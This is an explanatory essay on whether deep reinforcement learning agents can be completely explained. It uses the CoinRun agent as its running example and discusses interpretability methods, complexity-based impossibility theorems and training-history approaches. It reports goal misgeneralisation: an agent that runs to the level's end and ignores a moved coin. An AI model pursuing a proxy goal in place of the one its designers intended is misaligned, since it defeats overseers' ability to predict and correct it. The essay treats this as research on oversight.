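# The limits of explaining deep reinforcement learning agents, and whether a complete explanation is possible in principle

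## How a reinforcement learning agent is trained and what explaining it can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns what to do from rewards, without being told the right move for each situation. The agent observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many repetitions, training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. These agents play games, control robots and, more recently, operate software tools for users.

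A trained agent consists of weights, the numbers inside its network that training adjusts and that determine how it responds. An engineer can print out every weight and still not know why the agent took a particular action. This makes oversight harder, meaning the work of predicting, checking, correcting or stopping an agent. Can such an agent ever be completely explained, and do its overseers need it to be?

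There are roughly four views on whether an agent can be explained completely. Some researchers hold that no explanation a person can read will ever match an agent completely. Others hold that nobody can explain a finished agent without the history of its training. A third group disagrees with both, holding that a complete explanation exists and that patient research can find it. A fourth thinks the question matters less than it seems, because partial explanations are enough for oversight.

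### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the standard model of the problem, which consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a reward function that gives a number for taking an action in a state, and a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state. A policy maps what the agent observes to its actions, either by naming one action for each state or by giving each action a probability. Training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

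Many methods get there by way of the Q-value, the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. The oldest and plainest version, Q-learning, keeps a table with one entry per pair of state and action, and corrects an entry after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward just received, and s′ is the state that followed. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count less, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

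Suppose a corridor has five squares, with a coin worth 10 on the fifth. The agent stands on square 3, where the table holds 4 for moving right. It moves right, gets no reward and lands on square 4, where the table holds 8 for right and 2 for left. With γ at 0.9, this step gives an estimate of 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for moving right from square 3. That is 3.2 above the old entry. With α at 0.5, the update closes half of that gap, so the new entry is 5.6. The agent moves right again and reaches the coin, which ends the episode. No future reward enters the sum, and the entry for moving right from square 4 rises from 8 to 9. On the next pass the estimate for square 3 will rise again, as value spreads backwards from the coin one step at a time.

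This table doesn't include the coin. The entry "square 4, right: 9" would stay the same if someone removed the coin after training. A designer could add the coin's position to the state, but if the coin never moved during training, the rows for all its other positions would still hold their starting values.

### From tables to networks

A table works for a corridor, but the agents in this debate take pictures as input, often of 64 by 64 coloured pixels. With the usual 256 levels per colour, there are about 10 to the power of 29,592 such pictures, too many for a table. A neural network replaces the table with a formula whose weights transform the picture, layer by layer, into estimates or action probabilities. Saulières gives the Deep Q-Network, which approximates the Q-values, as the standard example. The training algorithm calculates how each weight would have to change to bring the output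 closer to the target, then adjusts all the weights slightly instead of overwriting one entry.

The network uses the same weights for every picture, so what it learns from one situation changes how it responds to others. This lets it handle pictures it has never seen, but it also means that a habit can't be traced to a single stored entry.

The agent in the next part learned by a related method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains two outputs together: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come from the current state. Training makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic's estimate, and less likely when it turns out worse. The critic's estimate guides training but does not pick the action, so the estimate and the policy can become inconsistent.

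Language models now learn to act in much the same way. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) trains a model that acts on the question, its own earlier reasoning and whatever its tools have returned. Each action is either a tool call or a final answer, and the reward depends on whether the final answer matches the known correct one. The tools' replies affect what the model does next, but only text the model produced counts towards the training update, as *A²TGPO* (2026) specifies.

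Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common algorithm for this, replaces the critic by having the model attempt the same task several times and comparing the rewards within the group (*Mind the Tool Failures*, 2026). If one attempt in four succeeds, the algorithm makes the actions in that attempt more likely and those in the other three less likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, the task contributes nothing to the update (*SENTINEL*, 2026).

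The training history of these models, meaning everything that led to their final weights, starts long before the first reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, list the usual stages for a leading system, in order: predicting large amounts of text, imitating good answers, reinforcement learning from human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

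### The agent that ran past the coin

The running example from here on is CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it. A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle is fatal. The coin gives the only reward, and the level ends when the character reaches the coin, dies or runs out of time after a thousand steps. A generator builds each level from a number, so the supply of new levels is practically endless. Researchers had been testing agents on the same levels used for training, which hides memorisation, and CoinRun was designed to let them test on new ones. Cobbe and colleagues still measured some memorisation in agents trained on 16,000 levels.

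Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) used the game for a different purpose in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which they renamed *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* in 2022, the title most people know. They trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always in its usual place at the right-hand end. Once the agent was good at the game, they put it into levels where the coin was at a random but reachable spot.

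The agent ran to the end of the level, sometimes bumping into the coin on the way but often missing it. It still dodged obstacles competently after the change, but what it pursued no longer matched what its designers had rewarded. Researchers now call this failure goal misgeneralisation. There was no mistake in the reward. In the training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end were the same event, so every number in the training run would have been the same if the designers had meant to reward reaching the end.

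Much of the coin-collecting may have been accidental. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that only moved right, right and up, or right and down got it in 55.50%. The small difference could easily come from better dodging. They also observed the trained agent jumping on the spot against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Their paper promotes a proprietary remedy, but these two figures do not depend on it.

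Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels, and tested each one on levels where the coin was always placed at random. The more often the coin had been placed at random during training, the less often the agent ignored it. A small minority of levels in which going right did not reliably lead to the coin was enough to change what the agent learned to pursue.

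They then compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

### Kinds of explanation

Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, with a cut-off in 2024, and sorts them by what they explain (a whole policy, a stretch of play or a single action) and how they explain it. Many of the methods are post-hoc, meaning they work from the finished agent after training. Others build an agent that is readable from the start. All aim for a faithful explanation, one that matches what the agent really does or computes and does not merely sound plausible. The methods differ considerably in how well they explain the CoinRun agent.

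The most popular way to explain a single action is input highlighting, usually with a saliency map, which is a heat map laid over the picture to mark the pixels that mattered. Saulières counts 32 such works. One way to make the map is to blur a small patch, measure how much the output changes, and repeat across the image. Another is to compute how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Koch and colleagues used the second method on the CoinRun agent's critic and found the end wall highlighted at least as strongly as the coin. They cautioned that the maps sometimes gave deadly buzzsaws a positive sign, and that they could not rule out from the maps alone that the coin mattered too.

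A surrogate is a simplified copy of the policy, used for the broader task of finding a short rule that would reproduce the agent's choices. Researchers record the agent's actions in many situations and fit a readable model to them, most often a decision tree. For CoinRun, the tree might be "jump if there is a gap ahead, otherwise go right". But a tree fitted only to the training levels would keep their ambiguity, because "go towards the coin" and "go towards the wall" would fit the recordings equally well.

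Summaries of behaviour have the same weakness. An algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS uses the agent's Q-values to find the states where the choice of action matters most, then shows a viewer short clips around them. This is a sensible way to learn what the agent does in those states. But in clips from ordinary CoinRun levels, the agent would dodge buzzsaws, reach the coin and appear to be seeking it.

Reward breakdowns split the reward into named parts so that an overseer can see which part the agent expected to gain from an action. A delivery robot might have one part for speed and another for safety. CoinRun has only one source of reward, so a breakdown would label all expected reward "coin", including the high estimates near the end wall that don't depend on a coin being there. An overseer who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that the agent was responding to a coin.

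A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the agent to act otherwise. Some methods generate an altered picture, close to the original, in which the agent would choose another action. Others compare the agent's run with an alternative one. Both kinds are rare, with five and six works in the survey respectively. Yet moving the coin, which exposed the agent's flaw, was a counterfactual test, and the hard part was thinking of the coin as the thing to move.

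Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the computations a network performs from its weights and internal activity, such as how a picture of a platform and a buzzsaw leads to a jump. *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 article by Hilton and colleagues, applies this approach to another CoinRun agent, trained for about 2 billion steps. They found features in the third of the network's five convolutional layers that respond to buzzsaws, enemies, platform edges and coins. They then edited the weights by hand to blind the agent to buzzsaws. Deaths by buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other failures hardly changed. This is some evidence for the explanation, since it could be used to predict the effect of the edit.

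It does not settle what the coin feature is for, because the same network also runs past a coin that has moved. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, also found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. They trained two helper programs to decide when the agent should hand control to an expert. The helper that used the raw picture called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that used the agent's internal state called the expert more often when the coin was absent (13.4% against 6.1%) and seemed to respond to ledges instead. Both findings could be true, since Trinh and colleagues studied a different agent and read the activity just before the output. A network could detect coins halfway through and no longer represent them by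 the end.

The last family explains an agent by its training. For the CoinRun agent, this means finding which experiences made it run right. Koch and colleagues answered part of this question by changing the levels and training again. Data attribution methods try to estimate which training experiences caused a given behaviour without retraining the agent to test each guess. Saulières lists only three works in this family, which look for the states with the greatest impact on an agent's training.

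### Three senses of "complete"

These methods aim at different things, and so do people who ask for a complete explanation. At least three demands go by that name.

An explanation is behaviourally complete if one can derive from it the agent's response to every possible input. "It moves right" describes the CoinRun agent better than "it runs to the end of the level", though the second description could easily have seemed adequate without a test. Koch and colleagues tested it by making the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent pursuing the states its critic rated highest would have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. Even "it moves right" is not behaviourally complete, because one can't derive from it when the agent will jump.

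A list of the action probabilities for every possible picture would be behaviourally complete, if it could be stored. It would not show how the network computes those probabilities from the picture. One network might detect a coin in the picture and discard that information while another never detects it, and both could produce the same list.

An explanation is mechanistically complete if it accounts for every internal step by which the agent produces its behaviour. If it covers all the agent's behaviour, it also gives the full list of responses, since one could follow the steps for any picture. An explanation of a single decision might not give that list, because a researcher could trace one jump over a buzzsaw through every layer and still not know what the agent would do at the next ledge.

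An explanation is historically complete if it also accounts for how training produced that behaviour and not another. The other two senses don't require this. If the CoinRun agent's weights were copied onto a new computer, the copy would make the same moves by the same steps. Studying its mechanism may show that it steers by walls and not by coins, but a historical explanation would add that the coin was at the right-hand end of 100,000 training levels. An engineer needs this additional fact to train a better agent.

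Researchers can also make progress on the historical question without examining the network's internals. The agents trained with a few moved coins show that the coin's fixed position made the difference. Brown and Young studied small maze agents that pursued coloured shapes, some trained on one goal and some on two in succession. Goals from the first stage persisted into the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences significantly. Using a model with only a few variables, they predicted from the sequence of training stages alone which objects an agent would favour in situations it had not met in training.

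A historically complete explanation needs more than a list of the training levels, because several goals can fit the training equally well. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It went to the star, favouring colour over shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually had more influence than colour. Networks have biases that depend on their design and on details of the task, and the explanation would have to account for these too.

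None of the three definitions requires that a person be able to read the explanation. If we take the definitions literally, the file of weights and the code that runs it meet the first two, because anyone with a computer can use them to derive the response to any picture and inspect every multiplication involved. Adding the starting weights, the random choices and a record of every experience and update arguably meets the third, since one could then replay the whole training run. One could fairly object that this reproduces the agent without explaining it, but that objection is about readability, which is a separate requirement and a hard one to meet. The CoinRun agent is tiny by present standards, yet reading its training record at one time step per second would take a person more than six years without a break.

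## The view that no readable explanation can be completely faithful

Some researchers hold that no explanation of a capable agent can be both readable and completely faithful. They argue that a capable agent contains far more information than a person can read and remember, so any explanation short enough to read must leave something out. Two recent papers turn this argument into theorems. Both measure size by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

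### Kolmogorov complexity

The string 01 repeated a million times has two million characters, but a one-line program prints it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. If a string instead records two million tosses of a fair coin as zeros and ones, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string will print it, and the best anyone can do is write a program that quotes the whole string.

Most strings of n bits have no pattern that would let a much shorter program produce them. There are 2^n such strings but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, so at most one string in a thousand can have a program that short.

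The choice of programming language matters little, because a program in one language will run in another if one adds a translator of fixed length. Theorems in this field therefore hold only up to a constant, which can be negligible for large objects but can dominate the result for small ones.

The conditional version of Kolmogorov complexity, C(y | x), is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x as input. A book printed backwards has high complexity by itself but very low complexity given the original book.

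### Rao's complexity gap theorem

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an AI system as a function f that maps inputs to outputs. An explanation is a simpler function g that a person could use to predict those outputs, such as a decision tree fitted to the CoinRun agent. A function is simpler if a shorter program can compute it.

Rao proves that if the complexity of g is lower than that of f by more than a fixed constant, then g and f must differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. But that program is shorter than the shortest program for f, which is a contradiction.

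This proof does not depend on neural networks or on how people read, so the theorem is very general, but it is also rather weak. It guarantees at least one disagreement but does not show where it is or whether it matters. The theorem would hold equally if an explanation of the CoinRun agent failed only on a frame of coloured noise that no level would produce, or if it failed on every level with a moved coin.

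Rao also tries to show how large the error must be. For a function that gives a random yes or no for each input, Rao claims that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is too strong, because an explanation that copied 60% of the table and guessed the rest would be wrong on only about 20%. The proof does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, so it still shows that a function without any pattern has no good short summary. But trained agents are not random functions, and "it moves right" already predicts much of what the CoinRun agent does.

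For smooth functions, whose output changes only gradually with the input, Rao gives an upper bound on the length of an explanation. The method cuts the space of inputs into small cubes, records the function's value at the centre of each, and uses that value for the whole cube. If each input lies between 0 and 1, the output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the explanation may be off by up to 0.1, then the method needs 64 squares for two inputs and about a trillion cubes for ten.

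A CoinRun picture has 12,288 colour values, and for that many inputs the method needs about 10 to the power of 33,722 cubes. This is more than the number of possible pictures, so a list of the answer for every picture would be shorter. The calculation shows how wasteful the method is, but a cleverer explanation could still be short. Rao offers a lower bound to rule this out, but it can't be right as stated, because it assigns a minimum error to every smooth function, even one whose output never changes, which a single line can explain perfectly.

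The same paper has a more hopeful result for inputs that occur in practice. If an input has 1,000 numbers but varies in only ten ways, the length of the explanation grows with the ten rather than the 1,000. This probably helps with CoinRun, whose generator builds every frame from a fairly small set of elements. However, an explanation fitted to ordinary frames would have misled an overseer before Koch and colleagues moved the coin.

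Rao concludes that regulators can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people understand and negligible error all at once. They could limit the complexity of deployed systems, accept some error and set standards for it, or stop requiring explanations that people can follow. Rao recommends that rules specify both the permitted complexity of an explanation and the permitted error, with stricter limits for riskier uses. On this account, complex systems could not satisfy a rule that demands "full explainability" without setting an error level.

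The advice to state a permitted error is sensible whether or not the trilemma holds. Whether it holds depends on how much error counts as negligible. If no error is allowed on any input, the complexity gap theorem supports the trilemma. If a regulator would accept one wrong prediction in a billion, the theorem leaves open whether a readable explanation could be that accurate.

### The quadrilemma of Suzuki and Wang

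An agent can be easy to explain because it is bad at its task. For example, "it always moves left" might completely explain a useless agent. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, therefore include performance in their argument. They prove what they call a quadrilemma, in which four conditions cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness.

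Suzuki and Wang's definition of an AI system covers any program that takes an input x and gives each possible output y a probability Q(y | x). An explanation is completely faithful for x if a fixed interpreter program can use it to calculate all those probabilities to any desired precision. The explanation may be in English, as long as the interpreter can process it. Such an explanation is behaviourally complete, but only for that input. They add that the argument extends to the system's internal activity if that activity is counted as part of the output.

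They measure performance by log perplexity, −log Q(y | x), where x is the input and y is the correct output. This is zero if the system was certain of the correct output, and it rises by one bit each time the probability assigned to that output halves. They measure the complexity of the environment by C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. They assume that any interpretable explanation must be short enough to read, but they do not try to define interpretability.

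The theorem, with lengths in bits and averages over inputs and their correct outputs, is:

average of −log Q(y | x) + average length of the explanation ≥ average of C(y | x) − small terms

The small terms are a logarithm of the explanation's length and a constant. The constant depends on the programming language and the interpreter, but not on the AI system, the input or the output.

To prove this, Suzuki and Wang build a program that prints the correct output, y. The program contains the explanation, from which the interpreter calculates the probability of every output. They then lay the outputs side by side along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as wide as its probability. Any number inside a stretch identifies its output. Wider stretches need fewer binary digits, and identifying y takes roughly −log Q(y | x) digits. The explanation, these digits and a fixed decoder together form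 a program that prints y. This program can't be shorter than the shortest one that prints y, so the inequality follows. The logarithmic term in the inequality accounts for the extra digits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the digits for y begin.

A system that accurately predicts a long answer with no pattern can't have a short explanation. Suppose the correct answer to some question is a particular string of 10,000 bits with no pattern in it. If a system gives this string a probability of one half, its log perplexity is one bit, so its explanation must contain almost all of the other 9,999. A system that spreads its probability evenly over all strings of that length can be explained in one line, but its log perplexity is 10,000 bits.

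Suzuki and Wang argue that if no short explanation exists, no long one is regular enough to be readable, because a regular explanation, like 01 repeated a million times, could be shortened by describing the pattern. They accept that a file of weights is a complete explanation, but not one a person could read. A person reading nonstop at an ordinary speed would get through about 4 billion bits a year, while a model with a billion weights typically takes up 16 billion bits.

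They conclude that complete faithfulness must be given up in most applications, because nobody wants to sacrifice performance or readability and the environment is fixed. They say researchers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and governments should write rules that assume explanations will always be incomplete. The exception is where a simpler, less capable system is good enough, since that system might have a complete explanation.

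### What the bound implies for an agent with four actions

For many reinforcement learning agents, the theorem is much weaker than these conclusions suggest. Consider an agent in a maze that can move up, down, left or right. Naming one of four moves takes two bits, so the complexity of the correct move is at most two bits plus a constant. The small terms on the right-hand side include the length of an interpreter and a decoder, which could easily be thousands of bits. The right-hand side is then negative, so even an empty explanation satisfies the inequality and the theorem rules out nothing.

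As stated, the theorem doesn't imply that the bits add up across all the situations the agent can meet. Suzuki and Wang note that an explanation of the whole system must be at least as long as the longest explanation for any single input, up to a constant. For the maze agent, the bound on that longest explanation is still about two bits.

This weakness extends beyond mazes. A program can always print an output by quoting it, so C(y | x) is never much larger than the length of y. The theorem therefore never requires an explanation to be much longer than the output it explains. It can still require an unreadably long explanation for an image generator, whose outputs can run to millions of bits, but for a chatbot that writes a page at a time, it requires at most slightly more than a page, which people can read.

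The bound grows if one treats a long run of moves as a single output. A run of T moves among four actions has complexity of at most 2T bits plus a constant. CoinRun levels last at most a thousand steps, so with four actions the limit would be 2,000 bits, or fewer than 300 characters of plain text. Even in this extreme case, the theorem would require only a few sentences of explanation.

Most runs would fall well short of that limit. If the correct moves are 600 steps to the right, a one-line program can print them. If the input includes a map of the maze, a short program that searches for the shortest path can print the correct moves, however many there are.

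A defender of the view could make the argument much stronger by testing the agent on a list of a million unrelated situations. The input is the whole list, and the output is the list of correct moves. An explanation of the complete policy has to work for every situation, so the bound on its length can rise to two million bits, about the length of a short novel, and a longer list could raise it further. But the argument depends on there being no short program that produces the moves from the situations.

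Perplexity is also a poor measure of performance here, because it requires a correct output. A reinforcement learning agent has only rewards, and several moves may earn the same reward. One solution is to count the agent's own moves as correct. The question is then the same as Rao's, which is how long a program must be to reproduce the agent.

### The training recipe as a short, complete description

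For some agents, that program is surprisingly short. Suppose an agent learned chess purely by self-play, which means playing only against copies of itself. Its training depended only on the rules of chess, the training code and a random seed, the number from which a computer derives its supposedly random choices. Running the same code with the same seed will produce the same weights, provided the computer also does its arithmetic in the same order. A short program can therefore repeat the training and then apply the finished network to any position to get the agent's response.

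Suppose this recipe takes up 100,000 characters, or 700,000 bits. A network with 20 million weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 320 million bits, more than 450 times as much. A larger network or a longer training run would hardly lengthen the recipe, because the designer would only change a few numbers in it.

The CoinRun agent also has a recipe of this kind. The game generates its own levels, so the game's code, the training code and the seed completely determine the agent. As far as anyone knows, a language model has no such recipe, because the recipe would have to include the human writing the model learned from, and nobody has a short program that generates that writing.

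A person could read 100,000 characters in under two hours and still know nothing about how the agent plays. Koch and colleagues had the whole recipe for their CoinRun agent, but they had to move the coin to find out that the agent would run past it. The recipe is short and behaviourally complete, but no overseer could use it to predict a single move without a computer.

This does not refute either theorem. Rao's applies only to explanations simpler than the agent, and the recipe is not simpler in the relevant sense. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that if a short program achieved the right relation between inputs and outputs, "the quadrilemma would not be a problem". They do not expect this to happen, noting that text generation worked poorly before large language models. Their expectation is reasonable for language but wrong for agents trained by self-play, if the standard is the agent's own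 moves.

The recipe also shows that a short explanation isn't necessarily understandable. Suzuki and Wang argue only that if every complete explanation of an agent is too long to read, then nobody can read one, and that logic is sound. But their argument doesn't apply to an agent with a short recipe, so for such an agent, the view that no readable explanation can be complete needs other support.

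The obvious candidate is computing time. Kolmogorov complexity depends on a program's length and ignores how long it runs. To get one move from the chess recipe, a computer would have to repeat the entire training run, which might take weeks. An overseer needs an answer in minutes at most, and a person working through the explanation by hand is vastly slower than a computer. One version of Kolmogorov complexity counts only programs that finish within a set number of steps. A one-second limit would exclude the recipe, and the shortest known program for the agent may well then be its file of weights.

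Suzuki and Wang list this gap among the limitations of their work and suggest studying tasks that need a minimum amount of computation. A theorem about such tasks would come closer to supporting the view, since a readable explanation has to be both short and quick to apply.

Applying it to a particular agent would still be difficult. Producing a short program for an object is enough to show that its complexity is low, but it is very hard to show that no such program exists. Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the field, proved that any given set of axioms has a ceiling above which nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular object's complexity lies. A time limit removes this obstacle in principle, because one could run every shorter program up to the limit and check whether any matches the agent. In practice, there are far too many programs to try.

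### Explanations that exist but cost too much to find

Other researchers have studied cases where an explanation exists, and is sometimes guaranteed to exist. They have proved that finding or checking it can take more computing time than anyone has.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) asks when a designer can remove an input, such as a sensor, without changing any of a system's decisions. If every combination of input values can occur, there is exactly one smallest set of inputs that preserves all the decisions. An auditor who had this set would know which inputs the agent's choices depend on. But Simas proves that checking whether even one input can be removed is coNP-complete when the auditor has a compact program for the system rather than a full table of its decisions, even if the system has only two actions.

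In practice, coNP-complete means that a refutation is easy to check but a confirmation is not. Two situations that differ only in one input but call for different decisions are enough to refute the claim that the input is unnecessary. Confirming the claim requires ruling out every such pair, and computer scientists know of no general method that avoids an enormous search. The claim that the CoinRun agent ignores the coin has much the same form. One pair of pictures could refute it, but the 950 images that Koch and colleagues used to study the critic could only make it more plausible.

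Simas also gives an example where the check was feasible. A program that recognised handwritten digits used sixteen blocks of each image, with four possible values per block. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve all its answers on 510 test inputs, but fifteen were needed to preserve them across all 4.3 billion possible combinations. The program was a decision tree, which divides the inputs into regions with one answer each, so Simas could establish this by comparing regions instead of trying every combination.

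Predicting the results of an agent's actions can be just as hard. In *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023) wanted to show users the best, worst and most probable course of events over the next k steps. They proved that finding the best or worst course is W[1]-hard. Unless a widely held conjecture is false, the running time of every general method therefore includes the problem size raised to a power that keeps growing with k. The same holds for finding the most probable course, except in a setting that allows only the most likely event at each step.

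The proof uses a classic puzzle in which one has to find a group of dots in a network that are all directly connected to each other by lines. The environment pushes the agent along the lines from dot to dot and colours each visited dot red. The agent's final reward is the number of lines missing between the red dots. The worst possible reward is zero, which the agent gets only if the red dots are all directly connected to each other. Anyone who could quickly find the worst case could therefore quickly solve the puzzle, which is known to be W[1]-hard.

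The agent's policy in this proof is to stand still, so "it stands still" is a complete three-word explanation of its behaviour. All the difficulty lies in the environment. An overseer could have a perfect explanation of an agent and still be unable to work out the worst thing that might happen to it.

Saulières and colleagues avoid the problem by approximating. They train a second agent to act as a hostile environment and a third to act as a favourable one, then run each for k steps. They tested this on Frozen Lake, a small grid game in which the agent often slips sideways on the ice, and compared the results with 10,000 random runs per starting position. The approximations were good, but they are not guaranteed to be. If the hostile agent has not learned the most damaging move, the user will see a worst case that is too mild.

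Researchers in mechanistic interpretability search for circuits, small parts of a network that carry out a particular task. In a network with 1,000 units, there are more than 10^41 ways to choose 20 of them, so nobody can test every candidate. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, proved that understanding circuits is computationally hard even without many of the practical obstacles that researchers face, and that accepting an approximate answer does not make it easy. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended this approach to a wide range of questions that researchers ask about circuits, and found many of them intractable even for simple types of network.

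Some questions are harder still, because no method can answer them in every case, even with unlimited time. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) shows that, under certain assumptions, one definition of the goal of reverse engineering leads to such a problem. The proof uses Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for all other programs, whether their behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This result could matter for an agent with unlimited memory, but is unlikely to matter for one that sees one small picture at a time, since a computer could in principle go through all the pictures.

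If no readable and complete explanation exists, better tools and more resources won't produce one, and an overseer can only ask for less or build a simpler agent. If one exists but is hard to find, luck, clever shortcuts or designs that make the search easier may still help, as the decision tree did for Simas. Hardness proofs also concern the worst networks anyone could construct, which training may seldom produce. Hilton and colleagues found buzzsaw detectors in a CoinRun network without first solving the general problem of finding circuits.

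## The view that behaviour cannot be explained without the training history

The proofs of Rao, Suzuki and Wang, and Simas all concern how well anyone could describe a finished system. Other researchers and several philosophers think that even a perfect description of that system would leave something out. They hold that an agent behaves as it does because of what happened during its training, so anyone who ignores the training can't explain the behaviour. Some offer this as advice about research methods, which is much easier to defend than the view, held by others, that the history is the whole explanation.

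### Structures left over from training

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, thinks researchers risk misunderstanding a neural network when they study only its final state. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she calls this habit "interpretability creationism" and compares it to an old mistake about the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries, Europeans believed that the nesting bird felt honoured by her guest, since she fed the cuckoo chick even more eagerly than her own. This explanation is wrong, but it fits everything one can see at the nest, and it would be hard to recognise that the nesting bird is being tricked without considering how the cuckoo evolved.

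Training may leave a network with structures it no longer uses, much as evolution left humans with a tailbone. Other structures may only ever have been side effects. A researcher who studies only the final network can easily mistake either kind for an important part of it.

Some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. Saphra explains in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that a network performs better if researchers stop such neurons from developing during training, even though they seem necessary for recognising cats. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe these neurons as a remnant of early training.

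Editing the finished network may not catch such errors. If switching off a neuron ruins the network's performance on some task, that suggests the neuron matters. But Saphra argues in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* that a leftover structure may have become so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does damage, even though the network no longer relies on it for its original purpose. A structure may also look unimportant at the end even though the network could not have reached its final form without it.

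Saphra's main example concerns language models that fill in missing words. Some of their attention heads, the components that relate one word to others, specialise in grammatical relations such as the one between a verb and its subject. Earlier researchers had found that removing these heads hurt performance more than removing others. But across 25 independently trained models, Saphra and her co-authors found no significant correlation between how strongly the heads specialised in this way and how well the model handled grammar.

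They then followed models through training. The structure appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, and grammatical ability jumped immediately afterwards. When they changed the training to promote the structure, both came earlier. When they suppressed it, grammatical ability stayed poor throughout.

So watching and altering the training settled a question that comparing finished models could not. This result is weaker evidence against studying finished networks in general, because removing the heads had already produced signs that they mattered, and that conclusion seems to have been right.

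Another of Saphra's projects shows a different way that a plausible story can go wrong. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and the models fell into distinct clusters that handled unfamiliar text differently. The team suspected that each run had become trapped in one of several basins. A basin is a valley that training can't easily leave, in a landscape where each point is a possible setting of the weights and its height is the error.

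However, the finished models were equally consistent with another explanation. One cluster might have contained slower learners that would have joined the better cluster with more training. The team examined several checkpoints and found that models near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, while some other models moved to the better cluster. Some models were therefore trapped, but not all of them.

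Similar checks could help with CoinRun, where Hilton and colleagues found a feature that responds to coins in the network of an agent that runs past them. The feature may have guided the agent early in training, before it learned that running right was enough, or it may never have affected the agent's movements. If the feature appeared just before the agent's scores rose, the first explanation would be more likely. Suppressing the feature during training would be a stronger test.

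Even examining only the start of training can be useful. Biderman and colleagues point to findings that saliency maps can look plausible on an untrained network with random weights. If a researcher gets an equally convincing map from the untrained network, there is little reason to believe that the trained network's map shows what it learned.

Saphra proposes only that researchers repeat their analyses on several checkpoints, to supplement their study of the final model. She accepts that some claims need no history, such as the claim that a particular neuron responds to a particular property. She also accepts that researchers have to intervene to establish causes, because watching the training isn't enough. Her position implies that people who study only finished agents will make more mistakes, but not that a finished agent is inexplicable without its history.

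### Why it did this and why it developed the habit

Biderman and colleagues, who include Saphra, make a more ambitious argument. They distinguish asking "why did a model do X on Y input" from asking why the model developed that behaviour. They grant that answers to the first question are useful, for example to companies that must show their products comply with regulations, but consider them "fundamentally limited" as science. An explanation of why the behaviour developed can apply to every model that a training process produces, rather than to one particular set of weights.

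They also think developers who neglect the second question treat symptoms rather than causes. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly images of white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the model as biased as before. If the developers had understood how the bias arose, they might have been able to prevent it.

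The philosopher Fred Dretske drew a similar distinction in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), between triggering causes and structuring causes. A triggering cause sets off a process, and a structuring cause is responsible for the process being set up so that the trigger has that effect. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates the difference with a friend's garage door that opens whenever the house gets warm. The heat bends a metal strip in the thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. That explains why the door opened just now, but not why anyone connected a thermostat to a garage door. The friend may have done it to cool the house, to let the dog out, or as a joke, and tracing the wiring would not show which.

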